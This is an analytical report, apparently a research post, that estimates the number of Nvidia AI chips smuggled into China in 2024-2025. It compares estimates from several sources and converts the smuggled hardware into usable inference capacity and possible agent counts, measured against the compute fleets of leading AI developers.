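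The estimated total is the sum of figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure is the CNAS median of 140,000 chips, with each chip counted as one H100. The 2025 figure is 312,000 H100e, the median from a new simulation. The same simulation gave a median of 240,000 before the Super Micro news, so that single case raised the median by 30 percent.

ChinaTalk also calculated its cumulative range by adding the two years' lower ends, 17,500 and 176,000, and their upper ends, 780,000 and 565,000. Unless the errors in the two years always go the same way, the resulting range is wider than a 90 percent interval, because both years are much less likely to be at their lower limits at once than one of them is.

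Epoch AI compared the three models year by year:

| Year | Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 1.71 |

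Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled is 24 percent higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's for 2025. Measured in H100e, it is 54 percent higher in both years. The gap is wider in H100e because the estimates assume different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and CNAS about 67 percent, with A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk's ratio of 1.44 H100e per chip corresponds to a share of around 30 percent, if each B200 or B300 counts as 2.5 H100e.

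ChinaTalk's total is also slightly inconsistent with this mix. If a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, the full set was worth 103,000 H100e rather than 140,000, and the cumulative total would be about 415,000.

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers from CNAS too. An error in the 2024 CNAS numbers would affect all three estimates.

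A second ChinaTalk article, written separately, used the needs of China's AI models to estimate the country's total computing power at 2.8 million H100e, nearly the same as the first article's total. The match does little to confirm the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips make up only 16 percent of the first article's total, which also includes just over a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. If smuggling had been twice as large, that total would have been about 3.3 million, still well within the second article's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

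### Evidence published since April 2026

Most of the evidence that has emerged since Epoch AI finished its model points to a higher total. Epoch's list did not include the $300 million worth of servers that Greg Lui allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024, which amount to about 8,600 H100e at the price in his indictment. The trade gap between Malaysia and China is only consistent with the existing estimate, and the servers in the Keelung case left in January 2026, too late to count in a total for 2025.

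According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), Bloomberg identified the buyer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company that lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space its purchases required. This shortfall makes it more likely that most of the servers went elsewhere, as prosecutors allege, and supports the upper part of Epoch AI's range for the case.

Epoch AI's highest estimate for Megaspeed is 50,000 chips. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* relays a newer report by The Information that at least 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s and worth about $7.5 billion, had gone to China since 2023 through Megaspeed and related companies.

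The 240,000 figure calls for caution because the $7.5 billion appears to be the value of everything these companies bought, including all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports. Nvidia had located about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and subtracting them leaves at most 154,000. Bloomberg's customs data also showed that more than half of Megaspeed's chips were of the newer Blackwell generation, which does not fit a stock of mostly H100s and H200s.

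Other reports on Megaspeed conflict in their details. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* cites a Financial Times investigation in which unnamed sources said that many of the processors imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had gone on to China. The Financial Times put Speedmatrix's imports at $4.6 billion in the year to December 2025, while The Information put them at $2 billion. Megaspeed's total probably includes many of the same servers, so adding either figure to it would count chips twice. NDTV also cites a Straits Times report that Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of racks without their processors. Mint cites a New York Times report that a US official who visited a Malaysian site in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which could have been awaiting either installation or shipment elsewhere.

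Even if the new claims are partly true, the estimate should not rise in proportion, because Epoch AI had already counted the newly discovered chips as part of the smuggling it assumed nobody had noticed. Suppose the claims raised the amount known to have reached China from 130,000 H100e to 210,000. If the detection rate stayed at 25 percent, the total would be 840,000. The total could equally have stayed at 530,000 while the detection rate rose to 40 percent. A newly discovered scheme is some evidence for both a larger total and better detection, so the estimate should rise, but by less than the full 310,000.

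The lower end of the interval, 290,000 H100e, should move more. If every allegation on Epoch AI's list proved true, the known cases alone would total 282,000 H100e, and Lui's servers would make up the difference. Each confirmed case therefore makes a total near 290,000 less plausible.

By far the highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the firm calculated later in 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. This figure excludes models that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. SemiAnalysis also claimed that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion.

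SemiAnalysis did not give a number of chips, so Tom's Hardware calculated one from the power figure. It found that 1.5 gigawatts would supply 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each. The H200s would equal 2.1 million H100e and the B200s about 3.75 million, both far above Epoch AI's upper end. This conversion assumes that the power figure covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of the server and the cooling, and these double the power needed per chip, the totals fall to between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100e. SemiAnalysis's figure also includes most of 2026. It is therefore closer to Epoch AI's than the headline suggests, though still well above the median.

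US officials have been more cautious in public. Engadget relays a Bloomberg report that they believe China has smuggled at least 115,000 restricted chips. That minimum is about a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that smuggling amounts to a few thousand chips a year.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is not known precisely enough to check estimates of smuggling. In Epoch AI's tally of customs and production data, published in October 2026, China accounts for about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, including chips made in China. Smuggling of 660,000 H100e would be about 3 percent of the world's stock, so an error of a third in China's share would be as large as the entire smuggling estimate.

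Overall, the evidence since April makes the total somewhat more likely to be above 660,000 than below it. But most of that evidence is press reports that cite unnamed sources, and it is not a good basis for a new central estimate.

### The case for a small total

Nvidia maintains that smuggling is negligible. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent" and called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. The spokesperson also said tens of millions of Nvidia processors are in service in approved countries.

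The half-percent figure is compatible with large-scale smuggling. If it refers to a stock of 20 million processors, it amounts to 100,000 chips, the same order of magnitude as the 157,000 on Epoch AI's list. The figure also covers only smuggling found in court cases. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be 400,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Nvidia's comparison with Chinese computing power is harder to defend. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had produced chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s (H100e). Even the low end of its range for smuggled chips would equal a fifth of that, and its median estimate is almost the same as the 460,000 H100e that China bought legally from foreign companies.

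Sceptics have a stronger case when they point out how little has been proved. Hao Global's 1,776 chips are the only quantity on Epoch AI's list that rests on a guilty plea. Willy Sun has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, but he did not confirm how many servers reached China. C4ADS could document only a tiny amount of smuggling from procurement and trade records, although it considers its own figures far too low.

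A low estimate using Epoch AI's method could count only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, or about 29,000 H100e. It could also assume that none of Megaspeed's chips went there and accept the other cases in full, which adds 30,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 80 percent, the total is about 74,000 H100e, a ninth of the central estimate.

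The assumptions in that calculation are all possible, but they do not fit the resale evidence well. The $1 billion in sales over three months of 2025 would account for 44,000 H100e, or 60 percent of the calculation's two-year total. The calculation also does not explain the dozens of sellers or the officials' minimum of 115,000 chips. For the total to be below 100,000, most of the public evidence would have to be wrong. That is a stronger assumption than the one needed for a total of 300,000, which is that investigators have already found most of the large schemes.

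Another sceptical argument is that even a large number of smuggled chips would matter little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* considers it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the largest American cloud companies. The institute's later estimate is consistent with this. But those companies together own most of the world's AI computing power, and 660,000 H100e would be a large amount for a single AI developer. It is about as much as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025.

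## From delivered chips to working inference capacity

A smuggled chip adds to inference capacity only when it is in a complete server, has power and cooling, still works and is running models. The usable fraction is the share of smuggled computing power that meets all four conditions. Nobody has measured this fraction, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e includes every chip that reached China, whether or not anyone switched it on.

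### What one copy of a model needs

Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In 8-bit form, each parameter takes one byte, so the model fills 397 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per chip, so it can hold one copy of the model with 243 gigabytes left as working space.

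Copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other, so two in different cities do as much work as two in the same room. In training, all the chips adjust the same parameters and must keep exchanging results. Blablová and Rahman (2025) explain in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that slow links leave chips waiting for data during training. A thousand servers spread over a hundred buildings would be a poor training cluster, but they could run a thousand copies of Qwen 3.5.

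Fast links inside a server matter for inference too, because the eight chips share the work on every token. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes per second per H100. Blablová and Rahman give a figure of 64 gigabytes per second for PCIe 4.0, a common standard connection. Loose cards without NVLink are therefore a poor substitute for a complete server when the model is too large for one card, though they can run smaller models well.

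Nvidia's newest racks extend these links to 72 chips. According to Tom's Hardware, smugglers prefer eight-chip servers because they are smaller and easier to move covertly. For a model of this size, the smaller servers sacrifice little performance. SemiAnalysis measured about 30,100 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack running Qwen 3.5 at 148 tokens per second per user. Interpolating between the firm's results for B300 chips outside such racks gives about 31,000 at the same speed. The rack has a modest lead when each user needs faster output, and larger models would benefit more from the rack.

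### Servers, power and cooling

Most smuggled chips on offer seem to come in complete servers. CNAS searched Chinese marketplaces and found 57 listings for H100 or H200 servers, with an average stock of 1,200 chips, and 75 listings for individual cards, with an average stock of 400 chips. Servers therefore account for about 70 percent of the chips listed, though this is a rough estimate because some listings were probably fake. CNAS also found banned chips on sale in servers from Chinese manufacturers such as Inspur, which suggests that someone in China assembles servers from smuggled parts. Chips that arrive loose may therefore still end up in working machines.

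Buyers can check a server before they take it away. Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), a Norwegian summary of the Financial Times' investigation, describes B200 racks, priced at about $500,000 each, that sellers advertised as "plug-and-play" and customers could collect after testing. At that price, each rack probably held eight chips rather than 72.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, a B200 1,000 and a B300 1,200. If the rest of the server and the cooling double the H100's draw, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. A single site of that size would be conspicuous, but inference can be split across many sites. Operators in western China were building dozens of data centers that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors in total, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Engadget. Three dozen sites would hold about 3,200 chips each, and each site would need about 4.5 megawatts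 if the chips were H100s.

Cooling is a bigger obstacle for the newest hardware. According to GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, the GB300 rack found in Shanghai is liquid-cooled. Its 72 chips alone would draw about 86 kilowatts at 1,200 watts each. The chips in an eight-chip B300 server need about 10 kilowatts, so an older data center could more easily accommodate a few of these servers than one full rack.

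### Software and repairs

Nvidia's software can run on smuggled chips even though the company refuses to support them. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found the 32 B300s in China Telecom's network through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that reports the health of its chips. Whoever ran the chips had evidently installed the program without Nvidia's help. Tom's Hardware notes that Lava could not tell where in the network the chips were.

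Hardware failures are harder to fix. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent shops have taken over this work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen such companies. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers, where it could test repairs under data center conditions. Another could repair 200 a month. The companies worked mainly on H100s, along with A100s and other chips, some of which had been running around the clock for years.

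Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If the dozen companies averaged 350 repairs a month, the mean of the two known figures, they could do about 50,000 a year, enough to maintain 100,000 to 250,000 chips. The true capacity may be lower, since the two companies that spoke to Reuters could be among the largest. Most smuggled chips were still young in mid-2025, so demand for repairs will grow as the chips bought in 2024 and 2025 age.

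The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, or 6 to 12 percent of the $23,000 that Hao Global paid per chip. Spread over two to five years, one repair costs 1 to 6 percent of the purchase price per year. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips for free during a warranty of about three years.

Downtime from a failed chip can cost an owner more than the repair. If each chip fails once every two to five years, a server with eight chips has a failure every three to seven and a half months. An owner who shut down the whole server for a month each time would lose 12 to 25 percent of its capacity. If the owner had spare chips to swap in, the loss would be close to the share of chips away for repair, about 2 to 4 percent. A large operator can afford a stock of spares more easily than someone who owns a single server.

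### Nvidia's "losing proposition"

Nvidia told the Financial Times in July 2025 that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. A spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* said that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang still held this position in June 2026, when he told shareholders that such data centers were a dead end because data centers are integrated systems that need trusted networking and continuing support.

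The technical half of the claim is weak for inference because one server can run a copy of a large open-weight model, sellers let buyers test servers, and repair shops fix the most common smuggled chips. Buyers also keep coming back. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Chinese research institutes and universities were still acquiring restricted chips in November 2026.

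Huang's argument is stronger for a training cluster with tens of thousands of chips, where one faulty link can hold up the rest. It may also apply to the newest racks, since there is little evidence that independent shops can repair them.

No one has publicly documented a very large site that runs on smuggled chips. The best candidate is the Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries a Bloomberg report that its operators planned for as many as 800,000 servers. The construction plans called for more computing power per unit of electricity than Chinese chips could easily deliver. But companies have disclosed only a fraction of the restricted hardware such a site would need. It includes one GB300 rack, one GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s, which together probably hold 300 to 400 chips. Another company,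 Shanghai Longjie, disclosed servers with Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, and borrowed 200 million yuan against restricted Nvidia chips. The companies' filings cover only equipment they used to raise money, so there may be much more. The filings show that restricted chips reached a working data center, but not whether the site is large.

The economic part of Nvidia's claim depends on when the owner bought the chips. The low Chinese rents of 2024 are weak evidence of what smuggling costs. They were for servers with eight A100s, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, and many of those chips were probably imported legally before the controls. Rent could cover the price of a B300 server bought in April 2026 in about three years. At December's price of 22 million yuan, the same rent would take almost ten years, longer than the server is likely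 to be worth running.

A developer that cannot buy the chips legally may still pay such prices. A Chinese data center operator quoted in Ta Nea's *FT* (2025), a Greek summary of the Financial Times' findings, said export controls would not keep the best chips out and only created inefficiency and profits for middlemen.

High prices also don't stop owners from running chips that are already installed. An eight-chip B300 server that draws 19 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about $17,000 worth of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about a twentieth of what it could earn in a year at April 2026 rental rates, so even an owner who overpaid for the server gains by running it.

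### Putting a number on the usable fraction

The usable fraction, u, is the product of four shares. The values below are judgments based on the evidence above, because no one has surveyed the owners of smuggled chips.

| Share of chips | Low | Middle | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in a complete server | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Most offers are for servers; some stock waits in warehouses |
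| With power and cooling | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Idle servers lose value; newest racks need liquid cooling |
| Working at a given time | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.97 | Repair intervals and the time lost to failures |
| Available for inference | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Owners also want Nvidia chips for training |
| Product (u) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.80 | |

The four shares are unlikely to all be at their low values or all at their high values, so the first and last products are extremes. The middle values give a usable fraction of about half.

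Availability for inference is the least certain of the four. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, where Huawei's software causes more problems. In December 2026, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that Chinese developers were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The article also mentions a report that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei chips, which would free Nvidia chips for other work.

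This share can also change much faster than the other three. Installing a server or building a power connection takes weeks or months, but the owner of a working training cluster can load a finished model onto it within hours. If every working chip switched to inference, the middle estimate would rise from 0.48 to about 0.75. An enforcer estimating how much hidden inference is possible, rather than how much is taking place, should use the higher figure.

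### Why H100-equivalents mislead for inference

H100e counts only a chip's peak arithmetic and leaves out memory. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses this measure. A calculation for a single user shows how much leaving out memory matters.

To produce one token for one user, Qwen 3.5 must read its 17 billion active parameters (17 gigabytes) from memory and perform about 34 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. An H100 can read 3,300 gigabytes per second, enough for 194 tokens. Its arithmetic units could handle about 58,000 tokens per second, so they would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Splitting the model over eight chips doesn't change that share, because both limits rise by the same factor.

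Operators narrow this gap by batching, producing the next token for many users at once so that one read of the parameters serves them all. Batching has limits because the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation or task. When each user needs very fast output, real chips don't reach even the memory limit. For one test on the B200, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a limit of 3,047 tokens per second per user and explains that chips fall far short of it because starting and coordinating many small programs takes time.

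H100e can greatly understate a chip's inference capacity, as the H20 shows. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much less arithmetic power than the H100 but fast memory. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an H200 has over six times the processing power of an H20. The H200 and H100 have the same processor, according to IFP, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. But SemiAnalysis found that the H20 generates text over 20 percent faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports the same advantage in peak tokens per second, but only for small batches. In those cases, an H20 is worth about eight times its H100e rating.

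The advantage shrinks when arithmetic matters more, such as when a model reads a long prompt or serves a large batch. In a test published by the developer site BestHub, single chips ran Llama 2 13B, a small, older model, for 16 users at a time. The H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 overall but took longer to produce the first token. This weakness would affect an agent that keeps reading new files more than a chatbot.

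Measuring in H100e also understates the inference capacity of the newest smuggled chips. A B300 counts as about 2.4 H100e, but in SemiAnalysis's tests with Qwen 3.5 it produced 9 to 11 times as many tokens per second as an H100. Memory size probably accounts for much of the difference. After loading the model, a server with eight B300s has about 1,900 gigabytes left for users' records, almost eight times as much as an H100 server.

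### Why CNAS found 6 percent and 10 percent

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 6 percent of the inference capacity and 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024. The H20 explains most of this difference. According to a footnote in its paper, CNAS assumed that developers could use 12 percent of the peak arithmetic performance of an H100 or Huawei Ascend 910C for inference and 40 percent for training. For the H20, it assumed 80 percent for inference and 60 percent for training.

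An H20 has 0.15 times an H100's peak, so its value relative to an H100 works out as follows:

Inference: 0.15 × 0.80 / 0.12 = 1.0

Training: 0.15 × 0.60 / 0.40 ≈ 0.23

Under these assumptions, the million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024 were worth a million H100s for inference, but only about 225,000 for training. Smuggled chips made up a smaller share of China's inference capacity than of its training capacity because the country had a large legal supply of chips that were good at inference.

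CNAS's median estimate for smuggled chips comes to about 103,000 H100e. Adding an assumed 650,000 H100e for Huawei's chips gives smuggled shares of 5.9 percent for inference and 10.5 percent for training, close to the published percentages. The Huawei figure was chosen to produce this match, but it is in line with CNAS's estimate that Huawei had enough imported parts for 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs.

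Parts still have to be made into finished chips, though, and You et al. estimate that Huawei's 2024 output was only 180,000 H100e. At that level of output, smuggled chips would make up 8 percent of the inference capacity acquired that year and 20 percent of the training capacity. CNAS's percentages may therefore be too low, especially for training.

The H20s that China had imported by April 2025 count as 220,000 H100e, a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. At 0.15 H100e each, that is almost 1.5 million chips. If each one generates text about as fast as an H100, these legal chips could rival all the chips smuggled through 2025 at that task. However, the smuggled B200s and B300s also outperform their H100e ratings at it.

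### From chips to agents

For an inference cap, a more telling measure than H100e is the number of AI agents a stock of chips could run at once. An agent here is one running copy of the work, such as a model writing code for a single task. Many agents can share one loaded copy of the model. Their number is

N = G × u × s / r

where G is the number of chips, u the usable fraction, s the number of tokens each chip produces per second across all its agents, and r the number of tokens per second each agent needs. With 100,000 chips, half of them usable, 1,000 tokens per second per chip and 50 per agent, the result is

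N = 100,000 × 0.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 1,000,000

so 100,000 smuggled chips could run a million agents.

SemiAnalysis measured the throughput of Qwen 3.5 in 8-bit form on recorded agent sessions. These measurements can replace the assumed value of s. The table still uses 100,000 chips and a usable fraction of one half.

| Tokens per second per agent (r) | H100: tokens per second per chip (s) | H100: agents | B300: tokens per second per chip (s) | B300: agents |
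|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 6,053 | 4.3 million | 57,140 | 40 million |
| 123 | 3,578 | 1.5 million | 38,904 | 16 million |
| 176 | 2,528 | 0.7 million | 22,316 | 6.3 million |

These numbers are upper bounds, because the measured throughput may include tokens the agents read as well as those they write. Agents often read far more than they write, since they reread files, test results and their own earlier steps. If nine out of ten tokens in the first row were input, an H100 would write only about 605 tokens per second, and 100,000 H100s would support about 430,000 agents instead of 4.3 million.

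Long contexts further reduce the number of agents that fit on a server. A model stores intermediate results for every token in an agent's context to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Suppose these results take 0.12 megabytes per token, a plausible size for a conventional large model. An agent with a context of 10,000 tokens then needs 1.2 gigabytes, and about 200 such agents fit in the 243 gigabytes left in an H100 server. If each agent has a context of 100,000 tokens, only about 20 fit.

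An H100 can read its entire memory about 41 times per second. A full server can therefore give each agent at most about 40 tokens per second, which sets the following limits on s:

10,000-token contexts: s = 200 × 40 / 8 = 1,000

100,000-token contexts: s = 20 × 40 / 8 = 100

The assumed 1,000 tokens per second is therefore reasonable for H100s with fairly short contexts. With r at 40, 100,000 chips would run 1.25 million agents in the first case and 125,000 in the second. Newer models often need much less memory per token of context, which would raise the second figure. Real servers would fall somewhat short of both limits.

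Larger models leave less memory for agents. A model with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes in 8-bit form and needs two H100 servers with a fast connection between them, which leaves only 280 gigabytes free across 16 chips. Even if the record for each agent stayed the same size, the number of agents per chip would fall by about 40 percent, for a total of 730,000 agents with short contexts or 73,000 with long ones. Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers would halve the memory they need but usually reduces quality somewhat.

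A stock of 100,000 chips could therefore run anywhere from fewer than 100,000 agents to many millions, depending on the type of chip, the model and the length of the task. The usable fraction matters less, because varying it across its whole range, from 0.14 to 0.80, changes the result by less than a factor of six.

A million agents would produce less research than a million researchers. Their output depends on how capable the model is and how well the agents can divide the work. AI research also requires experiments, which need their own chips. If the owner of 50,000 working chips reserved half for experiments, the million agents in the first example would become 500,000, with one experimental chip for every 20 agents. If the agents shared those chips equally, each could run a one-day experiment on eight chips once every 160 days. An owner interested in research would probably run far fewer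 agents and give each more chips for experiments. The largest experiments would also need fast connections between servers, which scattered chips lack.

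## The share of frontier inference capacity that smuggled chips could supply

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. It is also more computing power than one of the leading American developers was using at the end of 2025. Under an inference cap, the share would depend mainly on how strict the cap was.

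### The world's stock

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The low, middle and high estimates of smuggling are 1.5, 3.3 and 8 percent of that total. The total already includes most smuggled chips, because chip makers usually record a sale when they deliver to a server builder, wherever the server goes afterward.

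Not all of these chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were already running, their share would be 4.1 or 5.5 percent, respectively. If they took as long to install as other chips, their share would again be close to 3 percent.

The world total also includes a lot of computing power that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world total. They rent much of it to other businesses, and Google and Meta also use their chips to select advertisements and videos. Hidden capacity looks small as a share of the world total partly because most of the world's chips are used for other purposes.

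### China's stock

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases totals 282,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or produced itself. That legal stock is therefore about 1.13 million H100e. If U is the smuggled amount, the smuggled share of China's total computing power is U / (U + 1.13 million), which is 20 percent for the low estimate, 37 percent for the middle one and 59 percent for the high one.

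ChinaTalk counts a somewhat larger legal stock of 1.36 million H100e, which makes the smuggled share of the total 18, 33 and 54 percent for the low, median and high estimates. On either count, smuggled chips make up about a third of the total at the median and a majority at the high end. Including the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the three shares to 11, 22 and 40 percent.

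An official figure does not settle how much AI computing power China has. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so this would be about 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it meant 8-bit ones. It is also unclear whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

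For inference, the smuggled share of China's stock may be lower than these figures, because H100e undercounts China's H20s. If each of the almost 1.5 million H20s counted as a full H100, the legal stock would rise to 2.6 million and the smuggled share would fall from 33 to 20 percent. The unit also undercounts smuggled B200s and B300s, so the true share is probably between 20 and 33 percent.

### Huawei, licensed imports and rented chips

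Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and Huawei accounted for 700,000 of them. Epoch AI warns that these figures use rated performance, which may not match real performance. Production is also limited. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei could make roughly 750,000 chips in 2026. He had reportedly asked for 200,000 of them and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

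If all 750,000 chips were Ascend 910Cs, at about 0.77 H100e each, Huawei's output for the year would be about 575,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's central estimate for two years of smuggling. Liang's allocation would be only about 12,000 H100e, which helps explain why a developer might still want smuggled chips.

Licensed imports look larger than smuggled ones when measured by approvals. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that BIS approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. The approved chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs. An H200 counts as one H100e, and no chip eligible for case-by-case review can count for more than about 1.33, so the approvals cover between 880,000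 and 1.17 million H100e.

Few of these chips had arrived by July. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that none had been delivered by May, and a Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Even if five companies then received 10,000 H200s each, that would add only 50,000 H100e. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them. At the $23,000 per chip that Hao Global paid, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips.

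Beijing wants companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power for them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, while the city's 47 data centers have about 581 in total. The licensed chips held there will therefore add little to the number of chips running in China until Beijing lets them into the mainland or someone builds new data centers.

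Capacity rented abroad is the hardest of these sources to measure and probably the largest. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The US rule of November 2026 may reduce this capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the license requirement can apply even to chips already installed, if their data center later begins providing restricted access to a Chinese company.

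### One leading developer

Comparing smuggled chips with a single developer's fleet is more relevant to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates include rented chips but exclude chips that a parent company uses for other purposes.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
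|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 17% | 38% | 92% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 18% | 42% | 101% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 24% | 55% | 134% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 29% | 66% | 161% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 47% | 107% | 260% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 5% | 11% | 26% |

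The percentages use each developer's median. Google as a whole owned about 5 million H100e, and 660,000 would equal 13 percent of that, but Google rents out a large part of its chips or uses them for its other businesses.

The table counts all computing power, including what the developers use for training and research. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so it had about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of the year. If about half of the smuggled chips were working and available for inference, they would supply 145,000, 330,000 or 800,000 H100e. Halving both sides leaves the ratios at 17, 38 and 92 percent. If the owners moved every working chip to inference, the middle ratio would rise to 57 percent.

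Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this capacity at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Including all of it would raise OpenAI's inference capacity to 1.3 million H100e and lower the middle ratio from 38 to 25 percent.

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to the same documentation. If its chips were divided the same way, it had less than 600,000 H100e for inference, and the middle estimate of smuggled inference capacity would equal more than 55 percent of that.

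Epoch AI cautions that H100e conversions are most accurate for training. The error should still be modest when comparing the inference capacity of smuggled chips with that of OpenAI's fleet, because the mix of chips is similar. Blackwell-generation chips, such as the B200, supply about 63 percent of the H100e in Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet and a little over half of the smuggled H100e under its smuggling assumptions.

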